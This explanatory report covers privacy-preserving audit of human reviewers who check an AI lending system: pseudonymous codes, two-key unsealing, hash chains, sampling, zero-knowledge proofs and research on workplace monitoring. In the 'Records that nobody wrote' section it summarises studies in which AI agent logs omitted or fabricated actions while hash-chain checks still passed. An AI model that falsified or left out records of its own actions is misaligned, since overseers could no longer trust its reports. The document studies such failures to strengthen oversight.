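Airlines have long kept detailed records of individual work while restricting who can link those records to a person. Some aircraft recorders store more than 2,000 measurements, which an airline can use to tell, for instance, that a crew descended too fast. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), guidance from the American aviation regulator, describes how airlines hide identifying details when they first process the data. A "gatekeeper", normally a member of the pilots' association, can look up the crew for a limited time. The airline needs the gatekeeper's agreement before anyone follows up with a pilot.

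The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, goes further in its *Template Agreement for a Flight Data Analysis Programme (FDAP)* (2023). Everyone in the monitoring group, including the pilots' representatives, must agree before the crew can be identified. Only the pilots' representative may then look up who they were. The representative must tell the crew, and nothing goes on a pilot's personnel file.

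A template written by pilots is a negotiating position, but regulators have adopted some of the same ideas. EU rules reproduced by EASA, the European aviation safety agency, require flight data monitoring to be non-punitive and to protect the sources of the data. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* says management and crew representatives should sign the procedure that protects identities. CAA Oman's *Flight Data Monitoring Programme (FDMP FOQA) Manual* (2026), a compliance checklist, requires airlines to define when they may lift confidentiality, such as for gross negligence or a significant continuing safety concern.

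The comparison with lending has a weakness. Airlines mostly use this data to find trends, not to answer appeals from passengers. The lender owes individual applicants an answer, so it will probably have to identify people more often than an airline does.

### Two keys for a reviewer's name

The lender can start by replacing the reviewer's name on each case record with a new random code, so that a manager who reads the records cannot add up one person's decisions. An outside trustee, such as an audit firm, stores an encrypted list that connects the codes to names, and the personnel department has no access to it.

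Opening the list should require two keys, one held by the compliance department and the other by an employee representative. Suppose the password is a number from 0 to 99, say 17. The software gives the compliance department a random number, say 62, and gives the representative 55. The two add up to 117, and dropping the hundreds digit leaves 17. Either number is compatible with every possible password, so neither holder can work out the password alone. Real passwords are much longer, but the method works the same way.

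If a holder loses a key, nobody can open the list. The lender could instead require any two of three keys, but if the trustee held the third, the trustee and the compliance department could open the list without the employee representative.

The two sides should agree in advance on the grounds for revealing a reviewer's identity. These must include court orders and regulators' demands, since neither keyholder can lawfully refuse them. They should probably also include suspected fraud and complaints that the lender cannot resolve from the record. Each disclosure should reveal only one name, and the trustee should log who asked, for which file, on what grounds and who supplied the keys. The reviewer should learn of the disclosure no later than the end of any fraud investigation, and the employee representatives should read the log regularly.

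The lender also needs a fixed date for deleting the link between code and name. The British aviation guidance suggests keeping the full data until the review of an event is complete, and a reduced set afterwards. The lender could sensibly delete the link when the time limit for challenging the loan decision expires, unless a dispute is open. It can keep the rest of the record for as long as the law requires.

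Using a new code for every file also hides a reviewer who keeps making mistakes. *VeilFL* (2026), a design for organisations that train an AI model together anonymously, lets one group of keyholders establish that several faults came from the same participant, and a separate group identify that participant. The second group's honest members help only after an agreed number of linked faults. The lender's trustee could similarly check whether the same reviewer made the decisions that applicants overturned on appeal, and report this only above an agreed number.

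Revealing a reviewer's identity should require a fairly high number of overturned decisions. If the team catches half of the 300 errors in a month, the average reviewer misses six, so one overturned decision is not enough reason to reveal who made it.

Like *VeilFL*, the lender's seal would offer no protection if enough keyholders conspired. The review software also has to identify who is logged in, so the IT department could match login times to files unless the lender restricts and deletes those logs as well. A manager who assigned a file to a particular reviewer can identify that reviewer without the list.

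### Showing that nobody rewrote the record

Outsiders will judge the lender by records that the lender itself keeps. After a complaint, a manager could add a missing reason or change the time of a review so that it appears to have happened before the refusal letter.

Hash functions can make such changes visible. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different string. In a hash chain, each record's hash also depends on the previous one. *Mandato* (2026), a design for logging what AI agents do, uses a formula that amounts to

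*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ∥ *r*ᵢ)

where *r*ᵢ is the new record, *h*ᵢ₋₁ the previous hash, *H* the hash function, and ∥ means joining the two together. With invented hashes, much shorter than real ones, the lender's first three records might give:

- record 1 → 4e1a
- 4e1a and record 2 → 90c7
- 90c7 and record 3 → b35d

If somebody edits the reason in record 1, that record's hash changes to, say, 71f2. That changes the hash of record 2, which changes the hash of record 3, so the chain no longer ends in b35d.

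A dishonest lender could quickly recalculate the chain from the edited record onwards. To guard against this, the lender sends the latest hash at the end of each day to someone it does not control, such as the regulator or a time-stamping service. This is called a commitment. If the outside party holds b35d and the lender's records now produce a different hash, somebody has changed the records.

The lender should send the number of records along with the hash, so that outsiders can tell if someone later cuts records off the end. The hash chain in *PerceptFence* (2026), a tool that filters what AI assistants see on a shared screen, still passes its own check after this kind of deletion.

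Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, recommends a blockchain for the deposit but accepts that time-stamping services and similar logs also work. The lender needs an independent holder more than any particular technology. Brömme also stresses that everyone must write a record in the same format before hashing it, because "3 August" and "03/08" produce different hashes.

A deposit proves that a record existed by a certain time, but not when the reviewer acted. If the lender deposits its hash at 6 p.m., staff could have written up all the day's reviews at 5 p.m. If the lender holds refusal letters until the next morning, it can still prove that each record existed before the decision took effect.

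The applicants' data never leaves the lender, but anyone who can guess a short record can check the guess against its hash, as with hashed staff numbers. So the lender should add a long random number to each record before hashing it. When the retention period ends, it can delete the record and the random number but keep the hash, so the rest of the chain still works. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that retention rules have to leave enough of the chain to check.

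To verify one file, an auditor would have to work through a long chain of hashes. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. To check one file from a month of 6,000, the auditor then needs only that file and 13 other hashes, and sees no other applicant's data.

### Records that nobody wrote

A chain protects the entries in it, but it can't reveal a decision that was never logged. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrates this with an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent's signed log passes every check but lists only three emails with attachments, while the firm's mail gateway, which other staff run, shows four.

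In *Hearsay* (2026), Dai, Yang and colleagues tested this problem on real software. They added a hash chain to the records of a program that runs an AI coding agent, then made the program write false records. It left out the AI model's reply in 14 runs and recorded an invented sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Careful reading did not help much either. In a separate test, panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered records, but also wrongly flagged 10% of the untouched ones. Comparing the program's log with a second one kept outside the program worked far better. In one set of runs, this exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms over 84 clean records. It also showed that one widely used program, run as released, had accidentally left some of the model's actions out of 19 of 28 records.

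The experiment concerned AI agents, but the lender is in a similar position if only its review software writes the case records. It then needs what Zhao calls a second writer. The system that sends decision letters would work well, because every applicant gets a letter. If it sent 6,000 letters last month and there are 5,990 case records, ten records are missing. This check reveals unusually little private information, because the letter system needs only a file number and a date, and no information about the reviewer. The check is weaker if the same department controls both systems.

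Zhao also argues that, before anyone looks at the evidence, a claim should specify the rule, the period, the records that would settle it and who writes those records. For example, the lender might claim that a trained reviewer confirmed every refusal in March before the letter went out. If the review log is complete, one letter without an earlier review disproves the claim. To support it, the lender has to match every letter to an earlier review. If the lender lost a day of logs when it moved to a new server, nobody can tell whether the claim is true, and the loss is itself a failing.

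### Sixty files chosen at random

An auditor rarely has time to read 6,000 files. If a share *p* of them has a defect, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of *n* files is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the defect rate is 5%, the chance that a random sample of 60 files includes at least one defect is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. A defect here might be a missing reason, a missing file or a review dated after the letter. The AI system's error rate is also 5%, by coincidence, so the sample would contain only about three wrong recommendations, far too few to estimate the reviewers' catch rate.

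If the auditor finds no defects in a sample of 60, the lender can say with about 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of its files are defective. Almost 300 files a month could still be defective. A sample of 60 would probably miss a defect that affects 1% of files, and the auditor would have to read 299 to have about a 95% chance of finding it. Monthly proof drills are a much weaker sample, since 12 drills over a year would have only a 46% chance of including a file with a defect that affects 5% of files.

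The lender must deposit its hashes before the auditor draws file numbers at random, and it produces the files only after the draw. If it knew the numbers before depositing the hashes, it could alter those 60 files. The auditor should draw the numbers from the list of letters, because a sample drawn from the case records would never include a missing file. A file that the lender cannot find counts as defective.

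Sampling also protects the reviewers. Sixty files average 2.4 per reviewer, which is too few for an auditor to rank the reviewers sensibly, even if the auditor knew all their names.

### Proving that two people signed without naming them

Suppose the lender requires two qualified reviewers to sign every refusal of a large loan. The trustee could confirm that the two codes on a file belong to different trained people. In principle, a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof can replace the trustee. *An operational architecture for privacy-by-design in public service applications* (2020) describes such a proof as a way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, such as proving that you are old enough to drink without giving your age.

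For the lender it could work as follows:

- A training body checks that a reviewer is qualified and issues a digital credential, which the reviewer's device ties to a secret number *s*.
- To sign file *f*, the device calculates a tag, *t* = *H*(*s*, *f*), and a zero-knowledge proof that the tag comes from the secret number of a valid credential.
- The auditor checks the proofs for both signatures and compares the tags. If one person signed twice, the tags are identical.

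The tags change with every file, so the auditor cannot follow a reviewer from one file to the next.

*Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) explains that people stay anonymous only if somebody else could show the same attributes. If only two of the 25 reviewers are qualified for business loans, a proof that two such reviewers signed identifies both. A lender that issued the credentials itself could also create one for a nonexistent employee. The same paper describes credentials that several organisations must issue together, which would prevent this. A reviewer could still lend a colleague the device, so the proof shows only that someone used two credentials.

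Nobody appears to have deployed this for human oversight. Current research is about hiding other information. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) builds on a prototype that proves an AI agent's request complies with a policy without disclosing the private data behind the request. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) describes, only in theory, an AI system that could prove a claim about an employee's fitness for work without showing the employer the medical data.

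The law also creates little demand for anonymous credentials. The AI Act's two-person rule for remote biometric identification requires a log of who the two people were, so anonymous credentials would probably not satisfy it. With 25 reviewers, a trustee can do the same job and is much easier to explain to a court. Anonymous credentials might be worth their complexity for a pool of reviewers who work for many companies and have no trustee that all of them accept.

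### Inspecting records or handing them over

The auditor can read the 60 files at the lender's office or take copies away. On site, the auditor can also test the review software and ask to see any other file, and the applicants' and reviewers' data stay with the lender. But the lender's staff operate the computers, and nobody else can repeat the auditor's work later.

Copies of the case records let a second expert check the analysis. They also create another store of applicants' financial records, and whoever holds it might combine it with other data to identify the reviewers.

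A regulator may need to collect very little data, as American aviation shows. Airlines do not have to give the FAA their flight data to get a monitoring programme approved, and the agency does not expect to receive pilots' identities. The FAA examines the airline's plan, and under the 2004 guidance participating airlines share aggregate figures without names. The FAA therefore has to rely on the airline's own calculations. This reliance is easier to accept in a voluntary programme than after a complaint that a lender wrongly refused someone a loan.

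The lender and its auditor could combine the two approaches. The auditor would inspect the whole system on site and take away the hashes, the counts and redacted copies of any defective files. The lender should not promise reviewers that no authority will ever see their names, because the data protection authority can demand them.

Secure hardware is another option. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes running an evaluation in a protected part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program ran and that nobody changed the result. An auditor's program could check all 6,000 case records this way and release only the number of defects. The auditor would have to trust the chip's maker and would still need the list of letters to check that the lender had supplied every record.

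### An intact record of a careless review

Suppose the reviewer of the misread payslip glanced at the file for eight seconds, chose "income too low" from a menu and confirmed the refusal. The case record still contains all six items, the hash chain is unbroken, the letter went out the next morning, and a credential proves that a qualified person signed. This shows that nobody altered the record, but not that the reviewer paid attention. Zhao similarly argues that an approval cannot show what the approver understood. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) notes that logging can support human oversight but does not fulfil the AI Act's duties by itself.

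An auditor who compares the reason with the payslip will see that the reason was wrong. But attentive reviewers also miss errors, so one such file is little evidence of how the team works. Seeded cases and blind re-review are better evidence, and commitments can make both harder to manipulate. The lender can deposit a hash of its list of 200 seeded cases before the quarter starts, then include the outcome of each case in that day's hash. It then cannot leave missed cases out of its reported catch rate without detection.

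## How reviewers respond to monitoring and what to agree with them

Hash chains can reveal that a lender has rewritten its records, but accurate records will still mislead if reviewers change how they work to improve their figures. Reviewers have a reason to do this if they expect a manager to judge them on speed, overrides or seeded cases.

Most research on how people respond to monitoring comes from call centres, factories and laboratories. Very little of it is about people who check things for a living, and even less is about people who check AI systems, so the lender has to judge how far each result applies to its 25 reviewers.

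### Performance, stress and satisfaction

Two meta-analyses have pooled earlier studies of electronic monitoring. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples, mostly from the United States. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 samples with 17,512 people. The table gives the average correlation between monitoring and each outcome, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

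| Outcome | Siegel and colleagues | Ravid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) |
| Stress | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) |
| Rule-breaking | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) | – |

These effects are small. If an employer monitored half of a large workforce, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen monitored employee was more stressed than an unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if monitoring made no difference. Ravid and colleagues' enlarged 2022 analysis found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, although their earlier analysis found a slight gain in how well people did their assigned tasks (0.11).

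The purpose of monitoring may matter. In the 2020 analysis, people performed somewhat better when the employer monitored for safety or administrative reasons (0.16), and no better when it gave no reason (−0.07). The confidence intervals overlap, and Siegel and colleagues found no clear difference between purposes, so these results offer only mild encouragement to a lender that wants to measure its process rather than its staff.

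Siegel and colleagues' results on targets and feedback are more worrying. Monitoring had a correlation of −0.25 with job satisfaction where it came with performance targets, and −0.08 where it did not. Its correlation with stress was 0.27 where the monitoring system gave people feedback, and about zero where it did not. The feedback result is a reason to be cautious about showing reviewers each seeded error straight after they decide. A private correction that no manager sees probably feels different from a running score, but the analysis does not separate the two.

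Monitoring had a correlation of 0.16 with stress in studies of real workplaces, but no link with it in laboratory studies. In one laboratory study, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, which provides little evidence about someone whose salary depends on the figures. Half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier. Aloisi and De Stefano cite a more recent study by Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, that also associates algorithmic performance monitoring with job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family.

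### Why monitored people may break more rules

Monitoring can increase rule-breaking as well as stress. For *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that those under monitoring were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions and work slowly on purpose. Because employers may monitor more where people already misbehave, the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave another 200 employees a series of tasks and a chance to cheat, and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. The employees who were told this cheated more than the others.

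Monitored participants were also more likely to hold the person in charge of the surveillance responsible for how they themselves behaved. A reviewer could similarly reason that the lender is checking everything anyway, so a missed payslip is the lender's problem. No one has shown this in loan review, and cheating on a short task is quite different from approving a file without reading it.

Burbano and Chiles (2021), in *Mitigating gig and remote worker misconduct*, ran an experiment with gig workers. Telling them about the company's ethics code reduced misconduct, but the benefit largely disappeared when the company also said it was monitoring them. The researchers suggest that the workers felt less trusted.

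The study closest to oversight work concerns American airport screeners. After more than 7,000 passenger complaints in 2009 about property that vanished during screening, the Transportation Security Administration installed cameras at checkpoints, according to Boston University's *I spy with my camera eye*. In interviews with 89 employees and managers, screeners said managers noticed them only when they made mistakes. Screeners hid from the cameras, lingered in restrooms and, as Boston College reports, increasingly avoided their supervisors. *A Self-Fulfilling Cycle of Coercive Surveillance* (Anteby and Chan, 2018) describes how managers took this evasion as a reason for more surveillance, which led to more evasion.

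The cameras were there to prevent theft, and the interviews do not show whether screeners missed more weapons. Still, a lender should worry if its reviewers avoid their supervisors, because it relies on those reviewers to escalate difficult files and report when the AI system starts going wrong.

### A factory line behind a curtain

Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, tested what happens when managers see less. He studied a huge mobile phone factory in southern China, where managers could see the whole floor and track each line's output on whiteboards and computers. He placed students on the lines as ordinary workers. The other workers immediately taught them faster ways of doing the job and told them to switch to the official method whenever a manager came near.

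Bernstein then had a curtain hung around two production lines for five months. Each line had a day and a night shift, so the curtain covered four of the 32 shifts he was following. Output behind the curtain rose from 216 to 240 defect-free devices an hour, while the other lines stayed at about 218. Workers used the privacy to fix small problems themselves, try new methods and swap stations when someone fell behind.

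Managers could no longer see individual movements, but the company still measured each line's output and quality by computer. The lender would do roughly the same if it reported a team catch rate and recorded no keystrokes. But a faulty phone fails a test at the end of the line, whereas a missed error in a loan file can go unnoticed for years. Privacy could hide a reviewer's useful shortcut or a habit of skipping the payslip, so the lender can safely watch its reviewers less closely only if it tests the results.

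### How each measure goes wrong

The factory also had examples of false reporting. The operator of one line wrote on its whiteboard that it had made exactly 240 devices every hour, which was the target, without looking at the computer. He explained that managers came over to complain if the numbers differed from the target, and that the line always met its goal by the end of the day.

The table separates what researchers have documented from what is only plausible at the lender.

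| What the lender rewards | How reviewers could respond | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reviews | Leave easy files open | Plausible; factory workers sped up or slowed down to match a target |
| More overrides | Change sound recommendations or trivial details | Plausible; similar to the whiteboard |
| Written reasons | Paste the same sentence into every file | Plausible |
| Caught seeded cases | Warn colleagues | Documented for factory audits, plausible for seeded cases |
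| Few wrong overrides | Approve when in doubt | Documented among Polish employment counsellors |

Each reviewer has 20 hours for 240 files, an average of 5 minutes per file. Suppose half the files are easy and take 2 minutes, which leaves 8 minutes for each of the others. The lender then announces that it will question any review shorter than 4 minutes. If reviewers respond by leaving easy files open until the 4 minutes are up, the average is still 5 minutes and the log no longer contains any hasty reviews, but each hard file gets only 6 minutes.

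**Override quotas.** A manager who knows that 5% of recommendations are wrong might tell every reviewer to override at least 12 a month. In the month when reviewers made 180 overrides, 150 of them right, 180 decisions were still wrong after review. Reviewers would have needed another 120 overrides to reach the 300 required by the quota. If they had picked these at random from the files they would otherwise have approved, about 3 would have corrected an error and 117 would have replaced a correct recommendation with a wrong decision. The lender would have ended up with 294 wrong decisions, almost as many as with no review, and an override rate that exactly matched the AI system's error rate.

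Reviewers would probably choose more sensibly than that, or make a token change such as lowering a loan by €10. A token change does little harm to the applicant, but it makes the override rate useless as evidence. A reviewer who happened to receive only six wrong recommendations would also have to override at least six correct ones to meet the quota.

**Copied reasons.** If every decision needs a written reason, reviewers may keep a few sentences ready to paste. The lender cannot detect this by counting repeated phrases alone, since "income too low for the repayments" may be the right reason for dozens of refusals. It learns more by asking reviewers for one figure from the documents, such as the monthly salary, which a second reader can check against the payslip.

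**Shared warnings.** At the factory, staff who carried materials between lines warned workers when auditors were coming, and supervisors sent surplus workers to a rest area before visits. Reviewers could also tell one another what the seeded files look like. This might explain why the lender's reviewers caught 70% of seeded errors but only about half of real ones. They would score 70% if they recognised 40% of the seeded cases as tests, caught all of those errors, and caught half of the rest. A warning about an invented applicant is useless if that applicant appears only once. The lender should also vary the employers, layouts and types of error so that seeded files are hard to recognise.

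**Fear of blame.** The Polish counsellors had to explain themselves only when they disagreed with the program. The effect of such an imbalance is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the chance, in the reviewer's judgement, that a recommendation is wrong, *M* the blame for missing an error and *O* the blame for a wrong override. Overriding carries less expected blame than approving only if

*p* > *O*/(*O* + *M*)

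If both kinds of mistake bring equal blame, the reviewer overrides whenever *p* is above 50%, which also produces the fewest wrong decisions. If a wrong override brings four times as much blame, the reviewer doesn't override until *p* reaches 80%. If the lender instead punishes missed seeded cases four times as heavily, the reviewer starts overriding at 20% and rejects many recommendations that are probably sound. The formula leaves out conscience, which matters to many reviewers, but it shows how punishment in either direction can make decisions worse without changing anyone's ability to spot errors.

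### The case for some monitoring

Employers have good reasons to monitor that have nothing to do with distrust. The airport cameras were a response to a real public complaint. Thiel and colleagues accept that monitoring can deter specific misconduct, such as theft by restaurant workers. *The Invisible Eye* found that shorter gaps between assessments in call-centre work were associated with better call quality. Siegel and colleagues left out studies of hand hygiene in hospitals because it is a single, well-defined behaviour, so their average is of little use for judging narrow checks, such as whether anyone opened the payslip before a refusal.

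Monitoring can also protect reviewers. If an applicant complains, the case record may show that the screen never displayed the second payslip. Workload figures may show that reviewers had 5 minutes for work that takes 12. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that employers may expect more output because AI supposedly makes people faster, even when workers spend a lot of time checking unreliable results. A team average from a two-week sample could be the reviewers' best argument against a quota of 240 files.

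These arguments support keeping case records, testing the team and measuring workload. They offer much weaker support for a permanent score for each reviewer, which would add little to what the lender can prove and would give reviewers the strongest reason to distort the figures.

### When workers accept monitoring

Call centres are an example of employers moving from checking a sample of work to checking all of it. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed more than 700 workers in British call centres in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives at eight of these centres. Supervisors used to listen to a selection of calls. Now 81.3% of agents in telecoms and finance work under constant voice recording, which typically includes software that analyses each conversation's sentiment.

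Employers introduced the software to make assessments more consistent, but some workers reported unexplained drops in their scores. Union representatives feared the software might penalise accents, and said the scores could change the variable part of someone's pay by up to 40%. People felt less negative about the software where workers could challenge a score and a manager could correct it. Employers often consulted representatives only after deciding to adopt the software.

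Union representatives probably hear more from dissatisfied colleagues than from contented ones, and the survey does not show whether calls got better or worse. The findings on correction and late consultation still fit those of Thiel and colleagues, whose monitored participants cheated less when the researchers treated them respectfully and paid the promised reward. Ravid and colleagues also found better attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive, although people found every form of it stressful.

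Milanez's *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* describes a 2025 OECD experiment that tested consultation directly. Workers, managers and works council representatives at three German manufacturing firms discussed a simulated system for managing work by algorithm. The system's settings affected both productivity and job quality. The groups agreed on a design that they believed would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs.

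This is encouraging, but the participants judged the gains themselves, in a simulation, and the firms were in a country where works councils already have considerable power. Milanez calls for larger studies in other sectors and countries. The experiment was also about managing factory work. It shows that the two sides can negotiate a design, but not whether that design would measure oversight well.

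Evidence from companies is weaker still. TechTarget's *Ethical AI surveillance balances oversight and transparency* reports that Unidata, which collects and labels data, told its staff in advance what a new quality-monitoring system would record and had a human review every automated flag. A manager there said productivity rose about 18% in two quarters, and thought this was because people no longer had to work defensively. There was no comparison group, and another expert in the article warns that higher activity under surveillance may reflect fear. The learning company 5app shows employees their own scores, gives the personnel department only totals, and keeps individual scores out of appraisals and discipline. This arrangement is close to what the lender needs, though 5app measures communication skills in meetings.

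Researchers at the University of Technology Sydney have proposed a legal test requiring workplace monitoring to be "fair and reasonable", according to Information Age's *AI ‘supercharging’ surveillance of Australian workers* (2026). They would leave the details for each workplace to collective bargaining, and the lender's details would fit on two pages.

### Terms for the lender

The lender should start negotiating with the works council, or with representatives elected by the reviewers if there is no council, before it buys or configures the software. An agreement can rule out a lot of monitoring that the law might allow.

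| Term | What the two sides agree | Cost to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The lender tests whether review catches wrong recommendations, and does not use the data for pay, appraisals or redundancies | None for the team's catch rate |
| Permitted data | Decisions, reasons, the order of events, and seeded results under random codes; no keystrokes, gaze tracking or routine screen recording | The lender cannot show how long a reviewer spent on a disputed file |
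| Minimum group size | Ten reviewers, in groups fixed in advance | No figures for small specialist teams |
| Advance notice | Reviewers know that about 200 seeded cases appear each quarter, but not which files they are | The result describes people who know about the test |
| No discipline | Seeded results cannot lead to a warning, a dismissal or lower pay | The lender cannot punish someone on its clearest sign of rubber-stamping |
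| Access for representatives | They see the method, the used cases, the group results and the log of disclosed names | Details of future cases could leak |
| Unsealing a name | Two keys, agreed grounds, one name at a time | Slower investigations, and some repeated mistakes stay anonymous |
| Expiry | Individual results last until the end-of-quarter follow-up, and the agreement lasts one year | Nobody can recheck old individual results |
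| Review | After two quarters, and whenever the AI system or the reviewers' screen changes | New tests are harder to compare with old ones |

Several of these terms restrict monitoring less than they seem to. The minimum group size, for example, mostly rules out figures that would be too uncertain to use. A group of ten reviewers handles 80 seeded cases a quarter, which gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points after allowing for differences between reviewers. For a group of three, the margin would be about 24 points.

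The ban on individual review times has a bigger drawback, because the lender can no longer see which approvals were too quick for anyone to have read the file. The two sides could allow one exception, a temporary flag that sends these files to a colleague for a second look.

The notice to reviewers about seeded cases needs careful wording. If they know that 200 cases are split among 25 reviewers, they can work out that each person gets eight. If the software also reveals each seeded case straight after the decision, a reviewer can count to eight and relax for the rest of the quarter. The lender could prevent this by giving about half the reviewers, chosen at random, an extra case that does not count towards the result, so that after eight cases nobody can tell whether another is coming. This would take the team less than three hours. It is better than delaying the feedback, because people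 learn less from a mistake they made two months ago.

Knowing about the test may also make reviewers more careful. If the lender seeds cases all year, real applicants benefit from that care, and the catch rate is a fair measure of the oversight they receive. If it announces a two-week test and then stops, the result may apply only to those two weeks.

Managers are more likely to resist the ban on discipline than any other term. With most reviewers, managers lose nothing of value by accepting it, since a score based on eight cases is largely luck. Missing all eight is harder to attribute to luck. If everyone's true catch rate were 70%, a team of 25 would have a reviewer who missed all eight about once in 150 years. At a true rate of 50%, it would happen about once every two and a half years, so even this result justifies talking to the reviewer before drawing any conclusion.

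The agreement should say what happens when monitoring suggests that a reviewer has stopped reading files. Someone other than the line manager should talk to the reviewer about workload, training and health. The lender also has to consider the applicants, because a reviewer who approved every recommendation for a quarter would have let through about 36 wrong ones. Rereading all 720 of that reviewer's files would take 144 hours, but the lender could start with the refusals. If the reviewer has in fact stopped reading files, the lender has to be able to move them to other work, since it must assign oversight to competent people. A move without loss of pay is compatible with a ban on discipline, though the reviewer may still see it as discipline.

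The two sides also have to settle whether the lender can use what it finds in those 720 files against the reviewer. The ban means little if it can, but otherwise someone who deliberately approved files unread may escape any penalty. Some airline schemes make an exception for gross negligence. The lender could copy that, provided an employee representative has to agree that the exception applies, but a vague exception would bring back the fear of blame.

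In return, the ban should make the team's catch rate more believable, because reviewers have less to gain from warning one another. There is no direct evidence of this at a lender, so the lender should keep comparing seeded results with blind re-review. If the gap between the two narrows after the agreement starts, reviewers may have stopped sharing warnings, or the seeded cases may have become more realistic.

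Representatives can check that the lender keeps its promises on privacy, but they cannot replace an outside auditor, because both they and the lender look better if the catch rate is high. They should see the list of seeded cases only after the quarter ends, and can then use the hash deposited at the start to confirm that nobody changed it.

The expiry date gives both sides a reason to renegotiate, but it puts applicants at risk if the agreement lapses during a dispute, because testing stops while the AI system keeps making 6,000 recommendations a month. A single three-month extension would allow one more round of tests on the old terms. When a new version of the AI system arrives, the lender should keep some of the old types of seeded error alongside the new ones for one quarter, so that it can tell whether the reviewers got worse or the test got harder.
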